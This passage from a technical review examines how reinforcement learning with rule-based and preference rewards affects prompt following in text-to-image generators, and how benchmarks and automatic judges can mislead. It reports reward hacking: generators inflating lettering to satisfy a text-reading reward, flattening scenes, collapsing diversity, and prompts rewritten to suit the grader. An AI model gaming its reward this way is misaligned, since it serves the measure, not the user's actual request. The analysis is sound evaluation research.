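where $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number of objects the detector finds and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with four earns 1, a picture with three or five earns 0.75, and a picture with two or six earns 0.5. Writing "four" across the sky doesn't help, because the detector counts only giraffes.

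Partial credit matters when the generator rarely gets the number right. Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes, and a group of four pictures shows one, two, two and three. An all-or-nothing reward would give every picture zero, so the group would provide no training signal. This formula gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which GRPO converts into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training therefore makes pictures with three giraffes more common, which brings the generator closer to drawing four.

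For prompts about position or colour, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest for the right position or colour.

The second reward is for legible text. A program reads the lettering in the picture and calculates

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}},\, 0\right)$$

Here $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to get the requested text, and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the length of that text. A sign that reads "OPFN" instead of "OPEN" needs one change out of four characters, so it earns 0.75. The third reward is PickScore.

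The training prompts for the first reward came from GenEval's own templates. Liu and colleagues removed any that also appeared in the test, including those that differed from a test prompt only in the order of the objects. They used more prompts for the skills where the model was weakest, so about 41% of the prompts covered position and about 29% covered counting.

| GenEval category | Before training | After training |
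|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| **Overall** | **0.63** | **0.95** |

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.84 on the same test, and *PromptRL* (2026) has since reported 0.97 with another training method. Scores for positioning objects improved most. The original model already positioned them correctly in about a quarter of its pictures, which gave training plenty of successes to reinforce.

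### The same score with better or worse pictures

Liu and colleagues trained with each reward twice, once with a KL penalty and once without. They then checked image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts for testing general ability. The last three columns of the table give these scores. One measure, DeQA, is a vision-language model that rates visual quality and marks down faults such as distortions and damaged textures.

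| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
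| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

The two generators trained on GenEval have the same GenEval score, but the one trained without the penalty produces much worse pictures. Its PickScore fell by 1.18 points, which by the Bradley–Terry formula means people would choose the original model's picture about 76% of the time. With the penalty, DeQA hardly changed and ImageReward rose, although the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25. Training on the text reward produced the same pattern, with a smaller loss of quality.

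The penalty can preserve quality without lowering the final score because many different generators could reach 0.95 on GenEval, and the reward doesn't distinguish those that draw good pictures from those that don't. The penalty favours the generators closest to the original model, which already drew decent pictures.

Black and colleagues suggested, based on research on language models, that a KL penalty might have no benefit beyond that of stopping training early. Liu and colleagues' results count against this. Their penalised runs took longer but reached almost the same reward as unpenalised runs, with better pictures, whereas stopping an unpenalised run early would probably have left it with a lower reward.

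Training on PickScore without a penalty caused a different problem. The pictures converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. The quality scores still rose, perhaps because they measure much the same things as PickScore, as Liu and colleagues suggest. None of the scores in the table could have revealed this diversity collapse, which Liu and colleagues show only with sample pictures. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse, but PickScore was 0.10 points lower than without the penalty.

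Training on a rule-based reward without a penalty doesn't always do this much damage. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used the GenEval reward with no penalty to train a discrete flow model, which assembles pictures from a fixed set of visual tokens. Five held-out scores on DrawBench rose, and only the aesthetic score fell slightly. The damage therefore seems to depend on the generator and the training method as well as the reward.

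### How much of the gain is real?

A generator could score 0.95 by learning the objects and numbers in the training prompts without getting better at composition in general. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on 60 kinds of object and testing on 20 others. The score on the new objects rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The position score rose from 0.26 to 0.84, and the counting score from 0.53 to 0.86.

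Liu and colleagues also trained on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested on prompts for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The generator had learned something about number that also applied to larger counts, but it still got more than half of these pictures wrong.

They used T2I-CompBench++ as a third check. Its objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts.

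| T2I-CompBench++ category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in two dimensions | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in three dimensions | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Other relationships | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The generator improved most at two-dimensional position, such as "left of" or "above", which the training rewarded directly. Three-dimensional position, which the training didn't reward, improved less, and texture got slightly worse.

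These tests rule out simple memorisation, but the generator may still have learned to draw whatever the detector recognises best, perhaps isolated objects with clear outlines. That habit would also raise the score for new objects, because the tests with new objects and numbers use the same detector as the training. T2I-CompBench++ also relies on automatic judges, which may share some of the detector's weaknesses.

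The detector rejects some correct pictures. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures that eight generators made from GenEval prompts. The detector gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a bigger version of the model in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a score of 69.6%, while people gave it 77.0%. The gap reached 17.7 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The detector learned from photographs that usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people, and it labelled one generated dining table a bench.

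If the detector also underrated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by about seven points, people would have scored the original model at about 0.70. The real improvement would then be about 25 points instead of 32, if people agreed with the final score of 0.95. They might not, because the detector can accept malformed objects, as Hong and colleagues' broken pictures showed. Liu and colleagues used only automatic checks, so it is uncertain how large a gain people would see. The gain is still too large for this kind of detector error to explain by itself.

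The last few points on GenEval are more doubtful. In *EPIC* (2026), which tests a method for controlling generators as they draw, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. When most of the remaining errors are the grader's mistakes, a generator can raise its score by drawing pictures the grader is more likely to mark correct, even if they match the prompt no better.

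### "Very little reward hacking"

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that "very little reward hacking occurred", but acknowledge in their conclusion that "occasional reward hacking occurs for certain prompts" even with the KL penalty. Both statements can be true, because average scores can hold steady while images for some prompts get much worse. The quality scores also come from DrawBench, and the damage might be worse on short prompts like those used in training, where the generator was rewarded directly for passing the detector's checks.

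A human study supports a less favourable view. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on the text reward. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 training steps and to 0.95 after 400. The lettering grew until it dominated the pictures, and in one case a giant banner completely replaced a map. The cause was a weakness in the program that reads the text. It gave only 0.50 to a picture whose slanted lettering people could read correctly, so large, upright letters were a reliable way to raise the score.

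Wang and colleagues showed 21 people 20 sets of four pictures. Each set had one picture from the original model, one from each of the two Flow-GRPO checkpoints, and one from their method, GDRO, at a text score of 0.87. The participants chose a winner for text accuracy, match to the prompt and overall quality, or declared a tie between the three tuned generators.

| Share of votes | Text accuracy | Match to the prompt | Overall quality |
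|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO at 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO at 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO at 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between tuned generators | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

In most cases, people saw no difference in text accuracy between the tuned generators, so they could notice little of the rise from 0.87 to 0.95. The original model was rarely the best at text, but it won more votes for matching the prompt than either Flow-GRPO checkpoint. These prompts describe more than text, and rewarding text alone had made the pictures match the rest of the prompt less well.

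The GenEval reward led to a loss of detail too. By the time the GenEval score had risen from 0.62 to 0.89, many pictures were almost flat drawings. UnifiedReward's rating for alignment still rose from 3.30 to 3.45 out of 5, while its rating for style fell from 3.24 to 3.09. Checking one prompt-fidelity score against another won't catch this loss, because a prompt such as "a photo of two trains" specifies almost nothing about the scene, and a picture can lose its background and detail while still including nearly everything the prompt specifies.

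Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they list Flow-GRPO's batch size and learning rate but not the strength of its KL penalty. Their results may therefore be closer to Liu and colleagues' runs without the penalty than to those with it. But others have also seen quality fall. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with settings that largely followed the original. Flow-GRPO reached 0.96 on text, but DeQA fell to 3.46 and ImageReward to 0.69, both below the untuned model. On GenEval it reached 0.97 with less loss of quality, scoring 3.86 on DeQA and 0.88 on ImageReward.

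McAllister and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO eventually produced grid-like patterns, which faded in and out as training went on. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show sample pictures in *Flow-DPPO* in which Flow-GRPO also loses more image quality than their own method.

### Smaller gains on newer generators

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a lot of room for improvement. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) applied Flow-GRPO to two stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512. They tested prompt following on GenEval 2, which splits harder prompts into separate requirements and uses a vision-language model to check each one.

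| Reward used in training | FLUX.2-dev | Qwen-Image-2512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Preference score | 81.9 | 77.9 |
| GenEval 2 score | 84.5 | 79.6 |

The preference reward didn't help, and Yu and Lu's analysis of 307,772 pictures from four strong generators suggests why. Given two pictures for the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2 agreed on the better one only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on the generator. A preference reward like PickScore therefore provides little information during training about which picture follows the prompt more closely.

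The GenEval 2 reward helped, but the gains were under two points, compared with 32 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Scores on a separate test of overall quality stayed about level. The training was short, with 2,048 pictures and 128 updates, so a longer run might achieve more or do more damage. The same vision-language model graded the pictures in training and in the test, so some of the gain may come from adapting to its errors. The improvement was also uneven, with Qwen-Image-2512's counting score rising from 67.1 to 70.5 while its position score fell from 59.6 to 58.6.

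## Why do errors of counting, position and attribute persist?

People also find the most mistakes in counting and position when they check pictures from strong generators. When Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2, they had annotators check pictures one requirement at a time. The table gives the percentage of requirements each generator met. The generators date from 2022 to 2025.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
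|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 11.7 | 17.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 55.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

A generator can leave out an object, drawing the green bus but not the purple microwave when the prompt mentions both. It can also draw the wrong number of objects. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) includes a prompt for a kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools. FLUX.2 met nearly every requirement, while Hunyuan 3.0 miscounted most of the objects. A generator can swap attributes, turning "a brown dog and a black cat" into a black dog and a brown cat. It can also misplace objects, putting a green bagel to the right of a metal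 flamingo when the prompt specifies the left.

The best generators in the table almost never leave out an object. Kamath and colleagues report that many of the remaining attribute errors are swaps, so the right colour is often in the picture but on the wrong object.

### Sentences as bags of words

We would expect swaps if word order were lost between the prompt and the picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors before the generator uses it. Suppose an encoder gave each word a vector and added them up. "A brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" would then have the same sum, so the generator couldn't tell them apart. A representation that keeps the words but discards their order is called a "bag of words".

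Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder, which processes words in sequence. But CLIP's training does little to make the encoder use word order, because CLIP only has to match each picture to the right caption among many unrelated ones. The words "dog", "cat" and "brown" are usually enough for that.

Two tests made this weakness well known. Winoground, from 2022, pairs two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". On its strictest measure, which requires every match in both directions to be right, CLIP did worse than random guessing. ARO, from 2023, tests attributes, relations and word order, with wrong captions such as "the grass is eating the horse". Vision-language models of the time often failed to prefer the right caption. In notes from Carnegie Mellon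 University, students object that many of ARO's questions are easy to solve without the picture, because wrong captions like that one are implausible on their own. A good score on ARO is therefore weak evidence that a model understands pictures, though a poor score is still a sign of weakness.

Newer generators use stronger encoders. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from CLIP to T5, a language model with separate parts for reading and writing text, and then to general language and vision-language models. The generator in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as its encoder. Zeng and colleagues trained generators that differed only in their encoders. The T5Gemma family, newer relatives of T5, did best overall, ahead of a modern CLIP-style encoder and the general language models. Larger encoders weren't reliably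 better.

The connection between the encoder and the image network also affects prompt following. Zeng and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and gave text and image separate weights in the image network, which raised the score on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts, from 84.66 to 86.82. Adding a CLIP-style encoder to the original design raised it only to 85.72. Both comparisons show better prompt following in general, but neither isolates word order, so they don't prove that swaps have stopped.

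Prompt rewriting gives another clue about where information is lost. A language model expands the short prompt into a detailed paragraph before the generator receives it. For instance, "A photo of a dog right of a teddy bear" becomes several sentences about the bear, followed by several about the dog to its right. Kamath and colleagues found that people accepted 73.1% of FLUX.1-dev's pictures for plain GenEval prompts and 95.3% for rewritten ones. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so it could already draw most of the scenes it had got wrong, and much of the trouble with short prompts lay in getting from the words to the scene.

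### Judges that can't count at a glance

A reward model built on CLIP inherits CLIP's weakness with word order. Vision-language judges do better, but their answers depend heavily on how the program poses the question. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) compared a judge's answers with people's on 117 difficult questions, such as how many dice a picture shows. The judge agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly, and 91.5% of the time when it first drew a box around each object, checked the boxes, and left the counting to an ordinary program. It could recognise a die well enough, but its direct counts were unreliable. Training a generator on those counts would reward many pictures that show the wrong number of objects.

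*UniGenBench++* (2025) examined 168 cases in which the language model Gemini disagreed with people about whether a picture met a requirement. Composition and relations accounted for 53.0% of these disagreements. This doesn't prove that composition is harder to judge, because such requirements may also make up a large share of the test.

### Facts missing from captions and votes

Better encoders and judges can't supply facts that are missing from the training data. The caption "giraffes on the savannah", for example, omits the number of giraffes. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long, detailed captions produced stronger generators than training on short ones.

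Initial training alone can teach a generator to position objects well. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports a GenEval position score of 0.85 for a generator with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 0.34 and FLUX.1-dev 0.22. Rewards can't explain the higher score, but better captions may not explain it either, because the generators differ in many ways.

Preference data have a gap of their own. A vote between two pictures can teach a generator about composition only if the pictures differ in composition. Suppose a generator gets a prompt completely right with probability $p$, and the user compares two independent pictures. The chance that exactly one of them is right is

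$$2p(1 - p)$$

In Kamath and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 58% of its pictures completely right when the prompt had three requirements, and 4% when it had ten. If pairs of pictures were drawn independently at those rates, exactly one picture would be completely right in 49% of pairs with three requirements and 8% of pairs with ten. Votes therefore give the least information about full correctness on the prompts where generators most need to improve, although the two pictures can still differ in how many requirements they meet.

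When only one of two pictures matches the prompt, voters may still choose the other because it is prettier. This helps to explain why PickScore and GenEval 2 disagreed so often in Yu and Lu's analysis. The Carnegie Mellon notes list a lack of compositional information among the limitations of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore.

### What the standard tests can miss

The tests that measure these errors also have gaps. GenEval's 553 prompts are short, and their counts range only from two to four. Its object detector was trained on COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. To check colour, GenEval masks the background around an object and uses CLIP to identify the object's colour. To check position, it compares the coordinates of the objects' bounding boxes, with limits on how much they may overlap.

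Some correct pictures fail these checks. A picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the suitcase's bounding box lies largely inside the table's. An object with holes is hard to separate from its background, which can spoil the colour check. In one case, the detector mistook a correctly placed toothbrush for a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO tend to appear in bathrooms or hands, while birds tend to appear in the sky.

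Developers can also adapt prompts to the grader. *Lens* includes the instructions for a language model that rewrites GenEval prompts. The instructions describe how the detector works and call for a prompt that the generator can render "in a way that GenEval can verify". The language model also gets the grader's list of required objects, counts and colours, and must follow the list if it differs from the prompt. Users' prompts come with no such list, so a score obtained this way is weaker evidence of how the generator performs in ordinary use.

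T2I-CompBench is broader, with 6,000 prompts on attributes, relationships, numbers and complex scenes (*ELDiff*, 2026). According to *Draw and Tell* (2026), its official grader for colour, shape and texture is the vision-language model BLIP, which answers questions about the picture. For "a green bench and a red car", BLIP separately estimates the probability that there is a green bench and the probability that there is a red car. The score is the product of the two, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. An extra red bench needn't lower the score, because neither question is about that bench.

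T2I-CompBench uses an object detector to grade position and number, much as GenEval does. For other relationships, such as who is doing what to whom, it uses CLIPScore. CLIP is a poor choice for these prompts because they are the ones where word order matters most.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Draw and Tell* raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score for two-dimensional position from 28.06 to 35.02. Another paper scored the original model 7.2 points lower than *Draw and Tell* did, so the difference in set-up changed the score as much as training did.

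DPG-Bench tests longer descriptions. According to *FiRe* (2026), it has 1,065 prompts with 4,286 distinct nouns, and a vision-language model grades the pictures by answering questions about them. One prompt, which Zeng and colleagues reproduce, uses 77 words to describe a floral handbag beside a sliced avocado, with silverware and a water bottle. Partial credit can hide a serious error in such a scene. A picture that passes 14 of 15 questions scores 93%, even if the failed question covers the detail the user cared about most.

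Recent models have little room left to improve on DPG-Bench. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports scores of 87 or higher for its models in every column of its results. Both that report and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) warn that GenEval and DPG-Bench results can differ substantially from human preferences. Such a difference doesn't by itself show that the tests measure composition badly, because people also vote for pictures that look nicer. A fairer check is to have people judge only whether the picture matches the prompt.

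### How far GenEval drifted

For GenEval, Kamath and colleagues had three annotators judge each picture's match to the prompt and, in a separate question, its quality, which helped keep the two judgments separate. All three annotators agreed in 85.1% of cases.

| Generator | GenEval's detector | People | People, with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
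| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The detector scores Gemini 2.5 Flash Image six points below Qwen-Image, but people rate it slightly higher. Developers often report GenEval improvements of only two or three points, so errors of this size can easily reverse a ranking.

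Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They argue that the detector's results have become less reliable because generators' pictures have moved away from the photographs it was trained on. But the gap would widen even if the detector's error rates never changed, because better generators produce more correct pictures for it to reject. A detector that always rejected 20% of correct pictures and accepted 19% of wrong ones would underrate Stable Diffusion XL by 3.1 points, FLUX.1-dev by 9.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image by 17.3, and would overrate Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 2.4. These figures are all close to the real gaps, but for the other four generators in the study, such a detector would produce larger gaps than the real ones.

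The widening gap therefore doesn't prove that the detector handles new pictures worse than old ones. Either way, GenEval can no longer rank the best generators reliably.

Kamath and colleagues have better evidence of drift in VQAScore, the judge that uses one yes-or-no question about the whole prompt. They ran VQAScore with three vision-language models released at different times and measured how well each version separated correct from incorrect pictures, using AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of pictures that are correct. Each version did well on generators older than its vision-language model and less well on newer ones.

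### GenEval 2 and the arithmetic of long prompts

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, built from templates with 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and counts from two to seven. Each prompt has three to ten requirements, which Kamath and colleagues call atoms, with 100 prompts at each level. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep.

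The automatic grader, Soft-TIFA, puts a separate question about each requirement to Qwen3-VL and records the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to the right answer. It then combines the $K$ probabilities in one of two ways:

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{GM} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right)^{1/K}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of requirements met. The geometric mean (GM) penalises a single failure more heavily. Suppose a picture shows two pink pigs instead of three, and the probabilities are 0.98 for each of four requirements and 0.10 for the number of pigs. AM is 0.80 and GM is 0.62. A person would mark the picture wrong, so an average GM of 62 doesn't mean that 62% of pictures are right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GM was 44.6, while people found 31.0% of the pictures completely right.

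Soft-TIFA's GM still ranks pictures well. Its AUROC against human verdicts was 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore using the same vision-language model. Asking separate questions seems to help, much as drawing boxes helped the judge in *GenOlympiad*. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, 2026), a Qwen3-VL model of the same size agreed with people's preferences between two pictures only 59.4% of the time, although preferences are also harder to predict than facts. Soft-TIFA is weak on actions. It gave the four newest generators an average action score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

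People also judged each generator's pictures for half of the GenEval 2 prompts, with one annotator per picture. The table shows the percentage of pictures that met every requirement, without prompt rewriting.

| Requirements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 48 | 28 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | 58 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
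| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

Much of this decline occurs because a prompt counts as completely right only if every requirement is met. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would get a prompt with $K$ requirements completely right with probability $0.844^K$, which is 60% for three requirements and 36% for six. The measured rates are 58% and 36%. At ten requirements, the formula gives 18%, but the measured rate is only 4%. Long prompts therefore cause extra errors, or contain a larger share of difficult requirements such as counts and positions.

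Rewriting the prompts raised Qwen-Image's share of completely correct pictures from 26.8% to 35.8%, the best result in the study. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's share rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%.

### The best systems of 2026

In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that current models have "largely saturated basic prompt following". Their own test has 1,000 prompts, and its judge was trained on more than 130,000 pictures marked by people with art-school training. Each criterion is scored 0 for a failure, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. GPT Image 2 scored highest for matching Chinese prompts, with 65.85, followed by Nano Banana 2.0 with 62.40. The original Qwen-Image scored 50.72.

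These averages don't show how many requirements the generators failed. A score of 65.85 could mean that a generator passed almost every requirement and did excellent work on some, or that it failed a fifth of them and did very well on most of the rest. A low score is more informative. The best generator scored 43.3 on contact between people or objects, so at least 28% of its pictures must have failed, even if none earned more than a pass.

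*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) also reports lower scores for relations, on another test called T2I-CoReBench. GPT-Image-1 scored 84.1 on scenes with many objects and 72.7 on scenes with many relations. Nano Banana, another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored 85.7 and 72.6. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because Qwen-Image's relation score was 65.6 in published results and 80.0 in the study's own run.

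Hu and colleagues set out to find where the best generators still fail. *GenOlympiad* has 801 prompts designed to be difficult, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the picture met every hard requirement.

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
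| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 1.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

OpenAI's generators have improved quickly, but from a very low base. The scores leave out pictures in which the grader couldn't locate the objects it had to check. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their true results could be lower. The comparison also omits the newest models, such as GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, which Meow Apps (2026) compared in December.

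Across the tests, missing objects and errors on simple prompts have largely disappeared. In Kamath and colleagues' study, people accepted about 95% or more of the GenEval pictures from each of the four newest generators when the prompts were rewritten. GenEval's prompts cover counts up to four, left and right, and colours on two objects. Larger numbers, three-dimensional arrangements, contact between objects and prompts with many requirements remain difficult.

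Systems that check and correct their own pictures do better on long prompts. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent that plans a picture, checks it and edits it. The agent reached a GM of 84.3 on GenEval 2, against 44.6 for a single attempt by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Both the agent and the grader rely on automatic checks, so human raters might find a smaller improvement. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) edited partly correct drafts by GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana to build a set of reference pictures for GenEval 2's difficulty levels. Current generators can evidently fix some of the errors they make on a first attempt.

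*GenOlympiad* also suggests what still limits generators. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the score for quantity and precision rose from 13.2 to 24.3. Working out the details in words evidently helped, but most pictures were still wrong. GPT-6 Astra did better by writing a program to draw the picture, since a program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times. Its pictures were less attractive, with an aesthetic score of 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. On spatial prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with rewritten prompts, and even GPT-6 Astra's code got nearly three-quarters of the pictures wrong.

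## Does training on machine-written captions make generators follow prompts better?

A generator can't learn to count or place objects from captions that never mention numbers or positions. Developers can fill such gaps by recaptioning, in which a vision-language model writes new descriptions of the training images for the generator to learn from. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made the method well known in 2023, and most text-to-image models have trained on machine-written captions since then, according to Zeng and colleagues.

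### How OpenAI built its captioner

Most captions in large web collections are alt text, the text that a web page attaches to an image. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL-E 3 paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues, lists what alt text tends to leave out: background objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number, position, colour and size of objects, and any writing in the picture. Some alt text doesn't describe the image at all. For example, one photograph of a bathtub was captioned with an advertisement for a plumbing retailer.

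To fill these gaps, the team started from a language model, which predicts each word from the words before it, and gave it CLIP's vector for the image as an extra input. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(t, i) = \sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid t_{j-k}, \dots, t_{j-1};\, F(i)\big)$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th word of the caption, $k$ is the number of earlier words the model uses, and $F(i)$ is CLIP's vector for image $i$. Using the vector takes much less computation than processing thousands of pixel values. But CLIP captures relations between objects poorly, which may be one reason the finished captioner was unreliable about position.

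The first version of the captioner had learned from web captions and, like them, left out details. Betker and colleagues therefore trained it further on two sets of example captions, separately. Training on a small set that described only the main subject produced a captioner for "short synthetic captions". Training on another set that also described the surroundings, lettering, style and colours produced a captioner for "descriptive synthetic captions". For an image of a bathtub, the short caption is "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The descriptive caption adds three pendant lights, a window, a potted plant and a "serene and relaxing ambiance".

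Machine-written captions can share patterns, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop. A generator trained only on such captions may work badly with prompts that don't follow those patterns. The team therefore mixed in real captions. For each image it picked, the training program used the real caption with a fixed probability and the machine-written one otherwise.

### What the controlled runs measured

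Betker and colleagues trained three identical generators on the same images to isolate the effect of the captions. Each trained for 500,000 steps, with 2,048 images per step. One trained only on real captions, one on 95% short synthetic captions, and one on 95% descriptive synthetic captions. The team generated 50,000 pictures with each and averaged their CLIP scores.

Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored higher than the one trained on real captions, slightly when the test used real captions and by much more when it used descriptive synthetic ones. The team then compared training mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. They stopped the 65% run midway because it had fallen far behind. Among the other three, scores rose with the share of synthetic captions but stayed within a point of each other.

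The runs don't establish the paper's conclusion that synthetic captions have no downside. CLIP is insensitive to word order and poor at counting, so its score could rise because the pictures contain more of the right objects, even if their number and arrangement are still wrong. The larger gain also appeared on test captions from the same captioner that wrote the training captions. The gain was small on the real captions, which are a fairer test.

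DALL-E 3 trained on 95% synthetic and 5% real captions. On DrawBench, GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, judged 70.4% of its pictures correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions alone for this lead, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements that they didn't have the time or computing power to test separately. They also found that GPT-V's judgments were no better than chance on some kinds of prompt, including those that involved counting, so they had people compare the pictures too, and people preferred DALL-E 3's.

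### The same idea on open models

Segalis, Valevski and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner test at about the same time, using a method they called RECAP (*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2023). They fine-tuned an existing captioner on just 100 images, each with one short and one long human-written caption. They then used it to caption 10 million photographs and trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on an equal mixture of the short and long captions. As a control, they trained the same model on the same photographs with the original alt text.

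| Captions in further training | Successful pictures, COCO prompts | Successful pictures, DrawBench | Counting error | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.3% | 15.6% | 1.44 | 57.6 |
| Alt text | 33.4% | 13.2% | 1.47 | 57.4 |
| Machine-written | 48.1% | 22.1% | 1.32 | 62.4 |
| Real photographs, for comparison | – | – | 1.05 | 100 |

People counted a picture as successful only if it followed the prompt and had no major deformities. The control barely changed the automatic scores, so the gains in those scores come from the captions, not from extra training or better photographs. Recaptioning closed about a third of the gap to real photographs on counting, but only about a ninth on position. The position score is rough because it relies on CLIP to distinguish "under" from "in front of".

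Detail in the captions seems to matter more than clean wording. Training on short machine-written captions alone gave a counting error of 1.43, almost the same as the original model's. With long captions alone, the error fell to 1.32 and the position score reached 63.3.

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to 1.3 billion images. Their captioner, which combined the vision-language model LLaVA with the language model LLaMA-3, increased the average caption length from about 10 words to 49. They then trained small generators on different mixtures of old and new captions from the resulting dataset, Recap-DataComp-1B. The table compares the two extremes.

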